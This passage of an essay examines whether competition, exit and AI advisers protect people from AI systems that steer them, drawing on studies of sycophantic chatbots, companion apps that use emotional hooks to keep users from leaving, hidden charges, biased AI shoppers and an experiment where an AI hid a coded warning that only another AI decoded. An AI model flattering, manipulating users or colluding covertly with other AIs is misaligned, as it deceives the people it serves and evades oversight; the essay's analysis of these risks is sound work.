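Agreement can be hard to recognise as a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse, though other changes may have contributed. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway, largely because the users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

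### Rare cases in real conversations

The largest study of such influence in ordinary use comes from a team led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks:

- Claude might distort someone's beliefs about reality.
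- The person might hand her moral judgements over to Claude.
- She might let Claude make decisions or write messages that ought to express her own values.

One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated each risk in the rest as absent, mild, moderate or severe. In a sample that humans also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a fairly loose test on a four-level scale. The ratings measure potential for harm, because it is rarely possible to tell someone's values from a transcript. For instance, a "severe" rating for distorted beliefs meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information.

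Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though that would still be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. For example, they found signs that people had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that people regretted a message Claude had drafted in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so.

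In these conversations, Claude agreed too warmly with what people already believed more often than it invented things, which it seldom did. People then replied with more claims. In most groups of conversations about distorted beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This looks like a small version of the farm, with each answer changing what the person was ready to accept next.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Many of these people said they regretted it, which probably explains the low ratings. User ratings can therefore help detect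 influence that people notice and resent, but influence that succeeds in changing people's minds gets high ratings.

The evidence that users' approval taught Claude to behave this way is weak. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies. Its scores neither discouraged such replies nor clearly favoured them. The users' ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

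The study also can't show how much Claude changed anyone. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they got, and someone who already believes that her neighbours are spying on her may look for a listener who agrees. Moderate and severe cases became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have caused this, but people may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Above all, the researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so the farmer's path would look to them like five separate conversations, each with a satisfied user.

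### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer AI friends and partners, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, while others said that the AI needed the user or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

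De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on people. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. All five kept people in the chat longer than the farewell did. The most effective was a hook, in which the AI said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left. People who got the hook sent another 3.6 messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the polite farewell. They stayed out of curiosity, and a follow-up experiment found that people who got the hook did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got the farewell. In a sample of people who kept writing after any of the five replies, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite.

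In another experiment, people who read the hook rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. A rule against fraud also wouldn't prohibit the hook if the AI did have one more thing to say. The effect was small, about 80 extra seconds in a single paid session, and it doesn't show that anyone's wants had changed. The result is more relevant to the freedom to leave, because people can remain entirely free to leave while finding it slightly harder each time.

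De Freitas and colleagues audited the apps' replies but leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else, and whether the designers knew about it. Money is an obvious motive, and the exception, a wellness app called Flourish, sold no premium add-ons and is run by a public benefit corporation. But Flourish differs from the other apps in other ways too, so one exception doesn't show that money was the cause. Users create the characters on Character.ai, and the researchers chose popular ones, so a clingy character may have been popular because it was clingy. An investigator would need the companies' instructions and training records to tell these explanations apart, and might find that nobody had wanted the behaviour, as with the goodbyes at Meta.

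## Whether competition, exit and AI advisers protect people

So far the farmer has mostly dealt with one AI, alone. In a voluntary-choice system she could invite a second AI to bid for her zinc, end an arrangement that was going badly, warn her neighbours, or have an adviser AI read the contract. These safeguards require no rules beyond the freedom to refuse one party and deal with another.

### What rival sellers prevent

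A buyer's mistakes cost her less when several sellers compete for her business. In his lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, the economist David Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks eating an apple will save her life and would pay $10 million for one. She still pays the usual price, because a shop that charged more would lose her to the shop next door. But if she thinks only one farm's apples will save her, and the farm's owner knows it, he can charge her the full $10 million.

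In the earlier pricing example, an AI with no rivals charged almost as much as the farmer thought its offer was worth, so it profited from her error. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of supply. She then loses only if she buys something worth less to her than it cost to make. If a useless gadget costs £30 to make and looks worth £50, competition cuts her loss from £50 to £30. Because competition removes the AI's profit from her error, an AI that can influence beliefs has a reason to convince her that no other AI understands her farm.

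Competition can also protect people whose wants conflict over time. Laibson's example is a woman with 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. Today she wants to maximise

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes on the three days. Tomorrow she will maximise ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, which gives the last day less weight than she now expects. A trader with no rivals offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, which she likes at least as much as what she has. The next day the trader offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the remaining 1.46 and 1.46, and she accepts again. She ends up with less on every day than she started with. Economists call such a series of trades a Dutch book. If traders compete, they exchange one day's units for another's at par. She moves to 3, 1.5 and 1.5, then back to 3, 2 and 1, and loses nothing.

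Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove this in general in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The proof assumes that trading is free of other costs and that her preferences are time-separable, meaning that her satisfaction on each day depends only on what she consumes that day. Yariv and Laibson (2004) point out in an earlier version of the paper that if trading does have other costs, traders may still be able to drain the wealth of people who misjudge their own future behaviour.

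The farmer who sold one field at a time doesn't satisfy the assumption about preferences, because each sale made the remaining fields worth less to her. With rival bidders, she would probably have got a better price for each field, but she could still have lost the farm.

The theorem also guarantees less than its title suggests. If the woman in Laibson's example starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5, competitive trading again takes her to 3, 2 and 1. She still has six units in total, so nobody has drained her holdings, but she is worse off by her own standards on each of the three days.

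Adding sellers helps buyers little if products are hard to judge. Laibson considers buyers whose random errors in judging each product follow a bell curve. Going from ten sellers to a hundred reduces the markup over cost to 61% of its original level, and going to a million reduces it to 32%. The markup persists because each buyer's favourite still looks noticeably better to her than the runner-up, so its seller can charge for the difference.

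### Hidden charges

Competition can fail to protect people even when a rival could expose a trick at no cost. Suppose a product costs £100 to supply, and sellers wait until after the purchase to mention an extra that costs them nothing and sells for £40. Half the buyers are naive, so they don't think about the extra beforehand and end up paying for it. The other half are informed and avoid it, with effort they value at £10. The average buyer pays £20 for extras, so competition drives the base price down to £80.

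| | Base price | Extra | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | £80 | £40 | £0 | £120 |
| Informed buyer | £80 | £0 | £10 | £90 |
| Any buyer from an honest seller | £100 | £0 | £0 | £100 |

An honest seller who includes the extra has to charge £100. Naive buyers see only that £100 is more than £80. If the honest seller explains the trick to them, their best deal is to pay a rival £80 and avoid the extra, so the honest seller gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson (2006) call this the "curse of debiasing" in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, which uses a hotel example with the same logic. The curse holds however many sellers there are, and even if advertising is free.

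Whether sellers hide the extra depends on the share of buyers who are naive. A seller who reveals it can sell it to everyone, but only for £10, because informed buyers would avoid it at a higher price. A seller who hides it earns £40 from each naive buyer and nothing extra from the rest. Hiding it is therefore more profitable if more than a quarter of buyers are naive (10/40). Below that share, sellers reveal the extra and everyone pays £100 in total.

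Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer, though over a printer's life the ink costs ten times as much as the printer itself. A rule against fraud wouldn't forbid this if anyone who looked could find the price of ink. An AI wouldn't need small print, because it could use its choice model to predict which plainly stated terms a buyer was likely to ignore.

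In this example, sellers at least return their hidden revenue to buyers through a lower base price. Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, explain why sellers sometimes keep it. Suppose the product costs £10 to supply and every ordinary buyer pays the £40 extra. Competition should push the base price down to minus £30, but then people with no interest in the product would sign up, take the £30 and avoid the extra. Sellers therefore stop at about zero and keep £30 per customer. Cheap digital services fit this pattern well, so AIs that cost almost nothing to run might compete without returning much of what they earn from people's mistakes.

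### Loans that look cheap

Competition sometimes produces the harmful contract. *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) studies borrowers who care more about costs today than about costs later, and who slightly underestimate this tendency. Suppose a lender lets a borrower choose, on the day a payment falls due, between paying £701 then and paying £1,000 later. When she signs the contract, she expects that on that day paying £1,000 later will feel as bad as paying £720 immediately, so she plans to pay the £701. When the day comes, it feels only as bad as paying £700, so she puts off the payment and owes £1,000.

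The lender can break even while lending her £1,000, so the loan looks to her like £1,000 for £701. She therefore borrows more than she would if she could foresee her own behaviour, and repays later than she would have wished. A lender who offered honest terms would seem to charge her £299 more. Her misjudgement of herself is tiny (72p in the pound instead of 70p), but the contract turns it into a large mistake about the price. An AI with a good choice model could find the equivalent of the £701 figure for each borrower.

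Heidhues and Kőszegi say that US credit cards and subprime mortgages offered cheap terms to borrowers who paid on time and imposed large penalties on those who fell slightly behind. Both markets appeared to have plenty of competitors, and no subprime lender had more than 13% of the market.

### Leaving and warning others

Someone who discovers a bad deal can leave it, and if she tells other people, the seller's reputation suffers. Ayres and Nalebuff, whom Gabaix and Laibson cite, argued that some firms that sold expensive extras were short-sighted and would earn more from a good reputation. Customers learn from some kinds of harm. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) cites research on payday loans in which only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. But it also cites research that found people keep paying for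 subscriptions they no longer value, because each charge is too small to be worth watching.

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the profit from hiding a charge depends on how quickly customers learn about it. Suppose each customer in the hidden-charge example encounters the extra on ten purchases. A firm that reveals it earns £10 per purchase from every customer, or £100 each in total. A firm that hides it earns £40 per purchase from each naive customer until she notices. If half the customers are naive, hiding it is more profitable only if they take more than five purchases to notice. The practice would end if they noticed by the second or third. Gabaix and Laibson nevertheless expect hidden charges to survive, because new naive customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new ways of hiding things. A superintelligence could presumably invent new ways of hiding charges faster than people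 learned about them.

Steering is harder to notice than a charge for ink, because the buyer would have to know what she would have chosen without being steered. The ratings in Sharma's study suggested that people tend to approve of influence that has worked on them, so an AI that misled its customers could still earn a good reputation and attract more of them. A consumer group could compare farmers who had dealt with the AI to similar farmers who hadn't, and might discover a pattern that no individual could see.

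Noticing the harm may not be enough either. Leaving ends a continuing arrangement but doesn't return a farm she has already sold. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that lenders can charge a refinancing fee, that naive borrowers may put off leaving for a long time, and that those who do leave may sign another similar contract.

### Giving the buyer an adviser

An adviser AI of the kind the Foresight book proposes could read the small print in every contract, cancel unused subscriptions and remember last year's charges.

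But advisers could leave people without one worse off. If nine in ten buyers in the hidden-charge example had advisers who cut the cost of avoiding the extra from £10 to £1, hiding the charge would be profitable as long as more than 2.5% of buyers were naive. The base price would settle at £96, so people with advisers would bear £97, including the £1 cost of avoiding the extra, and the remaining tenth would pay £136. Balzer and Young find a related danger with a single seller. People who could easily become wary restrain that seller, because it loses them if it goes too far. If help reaches only those people, the seller has less reason to hold back with everyone else.

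Against a superintelligence, the adviser also has to recognise steering that no human would see. It may not need to be as clever as the seller, since it can often warn her that a contract is too complicated to judge without working out exactly where the trap is. It is less likely to notice that the seller has spent a year making her less fond of the land, particularly if she started using the adviser only last week.

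AI advisers can also be biased. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites a test in which the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Affonso then simulated a marketplace in which an AI shopper had similar biases, while the platform learned by trial and error how to rank products and the sellers learned how to describe them. Consumers' gains, measured as product quality minus price, fell by 37.1% when both the platform and the sellers learned, and by 27.0% when only the platform did. When only the sellers learned, consumers' gains rose by 9.6%, because the platform still ranked products by quality and the better sellers could spend more on their descriptions.

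The platform and sellers never communicated, so a ban on collusion would not have stopped them. The shopper was a formula rather than a real AI, and the harm disappeared when Affonso removed its biases, so better advisers might escape it. But the simulation illustrates a risk of relying on AI advisers, since a trick that fools one copy of a popular adviser will probably fool millions of copies. Human buyers don't share this risk because they differ from one another.

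The seller and the adviser could also collude deliberately. The Foresight book describes an experiment in which an AI had bad inside information about Microsoft that it wasn't allowed to reveal, but it was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in the company, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the message, but a second AI understood it. The book expresses the hope that AIs will read each other's code and so make promises they can trust. That would help an adviser make good deals for the farmer, but it would equally help an adviser and a seller keep a deal that harms her.

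Advisers may also favour whoever pays them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding an instruction of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) to the user's request removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve language models tested. The paper describes harmful sponsored products as an exception that matters for policy, because educating users doesn't deal with them. The remedy is easy to use, but the farmer has to suspect her adviser before she will think of it.

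### Checking that an adviser serves the person

An AI adviser's past recommendations may not reveal its preferences. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) models an adviser that has its own ranking of options and may also misunderstand the menu. The adviser recommends the option it ranks highest in its interpretation of the menu. The person sees only the recommendations.

Kops and Tsakas begin with a weak condition called monotonicity. If every option in menu S is also in menu T, then everything in I(S) must also be in I(T). Under this condition, several rankings may explain the same recommendations, so an adviser could agree with the farmer about every menu it had seen and still rank the options differently from her.

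A stronger condition, double monotonicity, removes this uncertainty by requiring that I(S) lie within I(T) exactly when S lies within T. Anyone who saw the adviser's recommendation for every possible menu could then work out its ranking and compare it with the farmer's. But the adviser could still be useless, even if it reasons perfectly and shares her preferences. Suppose both rank keeping the farm above leasing it, and leasing above selling, but the adviser always mistakes "keep" for "lease", "lease" for "sell" and "sell" for "keep". Asked whether to keep or lease, it thinks the choice is between leasing and selling, and recommends leasing, although they both prefer keeping.

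A further condition, idempotence, rules this out. It requires that interpreting an interpretation changes nothing, or I(I(S)) = I(S). Together with double monotonicity, it implies that the adviser understands every menu correctly. The adviser's recommendations then pass a standard test of rational choice: if it ever recommends x when y is available, it never recommends y when x is available. Kops and Tsakas prove the converse too, so passing this test on every menu is enough to establish both conditions.

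The test is hard to apply in full. Twenty options make more than a million possible menus, and the adviser must behave in the test as it will when the farm is at stake. The farmer must also have a settled ranking to compare with the adviser's, and she may not have one if her wants are changing. If she could already rank every option correctly, she wouldn't need an adviser. More realistically, she could test the adviser on choices she understands well, such as seed or machinery, and hope that it is as faithful about forty-year contracts. The result about weak monotonicity is a reason to doubt that it would be, since an adviser can agree with her on familiar menus and still disagree on others.

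### Choosing among many advisers

Perhaps no single adviser has to be faithful. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, describe a doctor who consults several AIs, each of which favours the drugs of the company behind it. If every company has an AI in the market, the biases cancel, and the average of the AIs' aims is the doctor's own. More generally, they assume that some weighted mix of the AIs' aims comes close to the user's:

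|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε for every action and every state of the world,

where u is how good the outcome is for the user, Uᵢ is how good it is for AI number i, wᵢ is that AI's weight (never negative), c is a constant and ε is a small error. Under further conditions, they prove that the user does about as well in equilibrium as she would with one perfectly faithful AI. In a test of the assumption, they rephrased one prompt 100 times to produce AIs that judged ethical questions slightly differently. The best mix came substantially closer to the original's judgements than any single AI did.

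This is the best argument for having many AIs instead of one, but it fails if they all share the same bias. If every AI wants the farmer's zinc, no weighted combination of their aims will be neutral on whether she sells. The proofs also require the AIs to commit in advance to how they will converse, and the equilibrium excludes collusion. In the version with the fewest other assumptions, the user must work out how well she would do with each AI and pick the best, which someone who can't detect steering would struggle to do.

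Using an adviser therefore shifts much of the difficulty to choosing one, but that choice is easier in some ways. The farmer can make it once, before any buyer has started trying to influence her, and testers can try an adviser on thousands of cases with known answers. One familiar risk is that an adviser that takes commissions from sellers can be free, while an honest one may have to charge a fee, so someone who overlooks the commissions will choose the free one.

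### If one AI is far ahead

Competition protects people much less well if one AI understands them better than its rivals do. Suppose that in the hidden-charge example, only one seller can identify the naive buyers. It privately offers each of them a base price slightly below the public one. Its rivals are left with the informed buyers, who avoid the extra, so the rivals have to raise their price to £100 with the extra included. The better-informed seller can then charge naive buyers just under £100, plus £40 for the extra, for a total of nearly £140. Naive buyers would be better off if every seller could identify them, because competition would cut their base price to £60. They would then pay £100 in total, £20 less than when no seller could identify them, while informed buyers would lose their £10 advantage.

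A dominant AI might exploit people less deeply than competing AIs would. In Balzer and Young's model, people can make an effort to become wary, and they do so when the harm from staying naive is large enough. A single seller therefore limits its exploitation to keep customers from becoming wary. Competing sellers can't, because milder terms would make their offers look worse and send naive customers elsewhere. Competition also returns profits to customers, so it often helps them overall, but in some cases the deeper exploitation outweighs this benefit. Balzer and Young think competition is more likely to leave customers worse off with temptations such as gambling than with goods such as gym membership. When it does, fewer people may be exploited, since more of them have become wary, so a regulator who counted only victims could mistake the result for success.

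That restraint depends on people responding to harm, and an AI that could steer them without their noticing would have little reason to hold back. A dominant AI would also leave the farmer with nobody better to turn to, since her adviser would be either less capable than the AI she is dealing with or another copy of it.

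## Using the same knowledge to offer better options

An AI that understands the farmer better than all its rivals do could also find her better deals than they, her adviser or she could. Suppose she thinks she must either sell the farm or leave the zinc in the ground. An AI that knew how much she wanted to keep farming, and how little she cared about the rock 200 metres down, might offer to tunnel in from a disused quarry next door and pay her a royalty, which she might never have thought to ask for.

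### Making her real value the goal

The AI in the earlier offer model looked for the offer that gained it the most, out of those she would accept. An AI that wants to help her solves a different problem:

maximise v(x), subject to v(x) + e(x) > 0,

where v is again real value and e is her error. The constraint stays the same because she can still refuse, so this AI also needs to predict her mistakes. It can explain a good offer that she would wrongly turn down, such as offer A in the earlier example, and leave out a trap such as C. It can also search far more offers than she could.

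The gain could be large. In the earlier case of a thousand offers, the offer that looked best to her was really worth about 23 on average, while the best offer was worth about 32. An AI that knew every offer's real value and could explain it to her would get her about 9 more points.

But helping her takes more knowledge than exploiting her. A choice model learned from acceptances and refusals predicts v + e, how good an offer looks. That is all a profit-seeker needs, because the sum determines what she will accept and how much she will pay. A helper has to separate v from e. If its estimates of real value have a correlation of r with the truth, the offer it picks from the thousand will be worth about 32r. Her own impressions have a correlation of about 0.71, so the AI improves on her judgement only if its r is higher. It could learn from the purchases people regret, or from how they choose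 once they have had time and good information. A superintelligence could probably use such evidence to estimate real value well, but only if its goals led it to collect that evidence.

### The trust game with a different goal

Dezfouli and colleagues' trust game came close to a controlled test of this argument. They trained a second trustee with the same model of people and the same learning method as the profit-seeking one, changing only how it scored points. The profit-seeking trustee scored whatever it kept in each round. The fair trustee scored nothing until the last round, when it lost points in proportion to the difference between the two players' total earnings. In games with 155 new people, the fair trustee left a significantly smaller earnings gap than either the profit-seeking trustee or one that repaid investors at random.

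Both versions sometimes began by making large repayments to an investor who had put in very little. They differed later, when the fair version repaid roughly in proportion to what she invested. An investor would have had trouble telling them apart in the first few rounds.

Equal earnings are also not quite what an investor would want. The experimenters give her 20 units a round and triple any amount x she invests, so she and the trustee have 20 + 2x to share.

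| She invests | Total to share | Each player's half | What she keeps if she invests nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

If the investor puts in five units and the trustee equalizes their earnings, she finishes the round with five fewer units than if she had invested nothing. She comes out ahead only by investing more than ten. The fair trustee encouraged larger investments over the rounds because they made equal earnings easier to reach. The experiment shows that the method can serve a kinder goal than profit, but also that such a goal can easily differ from the goal of the person it is meant to help.

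### Advice on thirty kinds of decision

Ordinary chatbots already advise people, and they tend to take the user's side, which could push users further in the direction they were already leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 decisions, such as how much to save, how much to give a stranger and how much tax somebody owes. Each participant faced ten of these decisions. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or first chatted with an AI for about three minutes.

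Of the arguments the AI raised, 62% supported her leaning. Yet the chat brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would widen that gap. It may have done so for one decision, how much to pay for two bags of coffee, but with 30 decisions tested, one such result could easily be chance.

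People's choices can converge without getting better. Two people who disagree about a tax bill converge if they both move towards the same wrong number. Only seven of the 30 decisions had a correct answer, and on those the chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, a small but probably real effect. For the other 23, such as how much of $3 to give away, the experiment can't show whether anyone chose better. People did become more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but this is weak evidence because steering can leave people just as satisfied, as it seems to have left Salvi's readers.

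Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot with an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of arguments supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and the convergence shrank to 0.03 standard deviations, which could be chance. People rated this version slightly less useful than the ordinary one. Among 102 other models, flattery showed no significant upward trend after 2024. The lower rating and the lack of a clear trend are mildly encouraging signs that competition may not reward flattery, though a three-minute chat is a poor guide to what people will want from an assistant they have confided in for years.

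Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a flattering adviser still helped because people expect flattery and allow for it. In their mathematical model, a slant that listeners know about does no harm on average, because they can correct for it. As the model predicts, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But the farmer can't correct for the AI's preference for zinc if she doesn't know about it.

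The chatbot in this experiment had no stake in anyone's decision, but that alone doesn't guarantee good advice. The neutral assistant in Sabour's experiment moved nearly as many shoppers to a harmful product as to the good one.

### Correcting beliefs and keeping to plans

Some bad choices rest on false beliefs, and an AI may be able to correct those. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* in 2024 that dialogues with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI did the reverse to Bob, who became a believer because believers were easier to please. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the trial as evidence that engineers can make AI persuasive, and it supports that claim as well as the claim that AI can correct false beliefs. The researchers chose beforehand which beliefs needed correcting. A farmer who changes her mind about the price of zinc after talking to an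 AI can't tell from the change alone whether she is now closer to the truth.

Other people know what they want and still don't do it. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, consider someone who wants to recover from a shoulder injury but skips her exercises, because they are unpleasant now and the benefit comes later. Their AI plans its help using a model of how she weighs the present against the future. In a simplified version where every session brings progress, she values carrying on at

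V = Gγᵏ − c(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ),

where k is the number of sessions left, G is what a working shoulder is worth to her, c is the unpleasantness of a session, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the next session compared with this one.

Suppose G is 20, c is 1, γ is 0.5 and quitting is worth nothing to her. With five sessions left, V is −1.3, and with four left it is −0.6, so she would quit. With three left it is 0.75, and she would continue without help. The AI therefore has to help her only through the first two sessions. It might ask her to imagine the recovered shoulder vividly, which can raise γ by making the future count for more. Raising γ to 0.7 for those two sessions would be enough. The AI might also lower c by offering her a small reward. A person with different values of c and γ would need help at other points or not at all, so the AI has to learn about each person before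 she gives up.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's lender profited from the same sort of impatience, but Nofshin and colleagues reward their AI when the person reaches her stated goal. They tested it on simulated people. A shoulder is also an easy case, because hardly anyone regrets having a working shoulder. A farmer might say she wants a comfortable retirement and mean that she wants a smaller herd, but an AI could meet her stated goal by buying her farm.

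### "Devil's Offers"

Leaving out bad options is harder to defend than adding good ones, because somebody else then decides which options the farmer never sees. Yudkowsky defended leaving out bad options in "Devil's Offers" (2008), an essay about John C. Wright's science-fiction novel *The Golden Age*.

The novel's society is close to a voluntary-choice system. Superhuman AIs called Sophotechs serve a rich civilisation that spans the Solar System, and the law allows anything peaceful. Wright explains in the appendices to his *Golden Age Trilogy* that the Sophotechs refused political power and even the vote. The College of Hortators tries to preserve shared values but can only organise boycotts. When the hero, Phaethon, comes of age and gains full use of a Sophotech's powers, his father warns him that a person can destroy his own memory or judgement in one foolish or angry moment, after which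 nobody may force a cure on him.

Yudkowsky considered this the great flaw in an otherwise attractive utopia. People would have to be stern with themselves all their lives, and the Sophotechs made matters worse by helpfully supplying temptations that people would not have met on their own. He distinguished between permitting a dangerous power and offering it. Someone who studies neuroscience until she can alter her own brain may by then know enough to leave it alone, but someone who is given the same power has learned nothing on the way. He suggested that the more dangerous an act is, the more of the work people should have to do unaided. In extreme cases they might have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, without textbooks. A voluntary-choice system is a marketplace, and he placed selling such powers in a marketplace somewhere between permitting and offering them.

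Yudkowsky was also arguing against his younger self, who had thought that a benevolent superintelligence should offer people lots of options and do as they asked. He later decided he had believed this partly because it was easy to persuade other people of it. A frightening future seems safer if you can tell yourself that you won't choose the bad parts. He compared this to an acquaintance who drives across the country, although flying is safer, because he dislikes giving up the steering wheel. Since people often choose badly and misjudge how badly, Yudkowsky was "quite ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence may not offer certain choices".

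His companion essay, *Harmful Options*, argues that an option can do harm even if nobody takes it. For example, a computer game would be less fun if the player could always see a corridor leading past all the enemies. One reader answered with later research suggesting that having more options has no significant effect on people's satisfaction. This weakens the claim about unused options but not the case for leaving out traps, because traps harm the people who choose them.

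### Who decides what to leave out

Hanson replied that the essay strengthened the impression that Yudkowsky wanted a "God to rule us all". If the answer to every objection is that the AI is wiser than the objector, nobody can use their own moral judgement to check it. And if the AI's design depends on its designer's intuitions, everyone else has reason to worry about those intuitions. Hanson also doubted that being able to recreate a power from scratch was much evidence that someone would use it well. Another reader pointed out that changing a brain is easier than repairing a bad change. A third objected that without textbooks people couldn't learn from one another's mistakes. Yudkowsky accepted this as fair and said he was used to AI research, where beginners fail without hurting anyone.

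Hanson's worry is most serious if one AI controls what everybody sees. With many AIs, the farmer can ask another for an offer that the first left out. But this weakens the protection she gets from an AI that withholds traps as much as it weakens the threat, since another AI can profit by selling them to her. Withholding protects her only if every capable AI does it, or if she has some way to keep traps from reaching her.

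### Contracts that bind a later self

The economist James Miller pointed out that Wright's novels already contain such a safeguard, the "werewolf contract", in which the signer appoints someone to keep him away from addictions and harmful changes to his mind, by force if necessary. Hanson agreed that this helped, because a person has to accept such protection only once to be safe from all later moments of weakness. Suppose someone has a 1% chance each year of ruining herself, which gives her a 63% chance of doing so within a century. If she also has a 10% chance each year of signing a contract that protects her permanently, the chance that she ruins herself first is only about 9%, however long she lives.

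Yudkowsky asked what gives a past self the right to coerce a future one, and whether a Christian could sign a contract that lets the Church convert her back if she loses her faith. He also asked why the law shouldn't directly outlaw bad states of mind, since refusing to enforce that contract would already rely on some view of which states are bad.

Miller answered that he wanted protection against temporary lapses. In a long enough life, he would almost certainly be much less rational for some hour than he is today, and he could do himself great harm then. He couldn't list every dangerous situation in advance, so it made sense to appoint a guardian to judge each one as it arose. Limits on what he could sign away would also save him from studying the fine print of everything he agreed to.

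This seems right about lapses, but it helps less with lasting changes in what someone values. If the farmer is about to sell in a panic after a bad harvest, her earlier judgment is better. But if she has slowly come to prefer living in town, a contract that keeps her on the farm may hold her to values she has outgrown. Wright's character Orpheus has fixed his values permanently, and one reader of the essay thought this had left him badly out of touch.

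Some people would also never sign. Phaethon refuses out of pride, and Yudkowsky thought it cruel to let people suffer horribly for such an ordinary fault. Miller conceded that many people alive today would do themselves great harm in Wright's world, and that he would want some paternalism from the Sophotechs.

In a voluntary-choice system, an AI can also offer the contract. The contract gives somebody else power over the farmer's decisions, so an AI trying to get her zinc would have a strong incentive to become her guardian.

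### Refusing with an explanation

One reader made a milder suggestion, that the AI should give reasons when it refused a request. If he asked it to make him less aggressive, it might answer that his aggression was part of what made him ambitious, and that by his own standards he was already too passive. It could then suggest a subtler change that would achieve what he wanted. Another reader wanted the AI to refuse outright only in extreme cases, such as a request for endless torture, and to let people ask for stricter limits.

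In the farm example, an AI following the first suggestion might show her a five-year lease and tell her that it had left out a forty-year contract because most people in her position later regretted signing one. She would then know that the contract existed and could ask someone else about it. This answers much of Hanson's worry, since she can question the AI's judgement and doesn't have to follow it. However, an AI with other motives could use the same explanation to discourage her from signing a contract that was good for her but unprofitable for the AI.

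### How much the AI has to care

An AI that leaves something off a menu may be protecting the farmer or itself, and she may not be able to tell which. What matters is how much weight it gives to her welfare. Call this weight λ, and suppose the AI maximises

g(x) + λv(x),

where g(x) is its own gain, out of the offers she would accept. At λ = 0 this is the profit-seeker, and as λ grows the AI comes closer to the pure helper.

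Suppose a sound lease would earn the AI 5 and be worth 10 to the farmer, while a contract that looks better to her would earn the AI 30 and cost her 20. If λ is the weight the AI gives her welfare, it prefers the lease only when 5 + 10λ > 30 − 20λ, or when λ is above about 0.83. An AI with a λ of 0.1 would treat her well whenever this cost it little, and might earn her trust over many years, but it would still sell her the contract. Knowing the farmer better helps the AI find both better leases and more profitable contracts that harm her, but it doesn't raise λ.

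The counterargument therefore depends on AIs that care a good deal about the people they deal with, a requirement the Foresight authors had hoped to avoid. But not every AI has to care. If the farmer's adviser cares about her and is capable enough to find good offers and recognise bad ones, the sellers' only goal can still be zinc. Engineers would still have to solve value alignment for the adviser and make it nearly as capable as the AIs it was protecting her from.

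## When consent counts and how advice differs from manipulation

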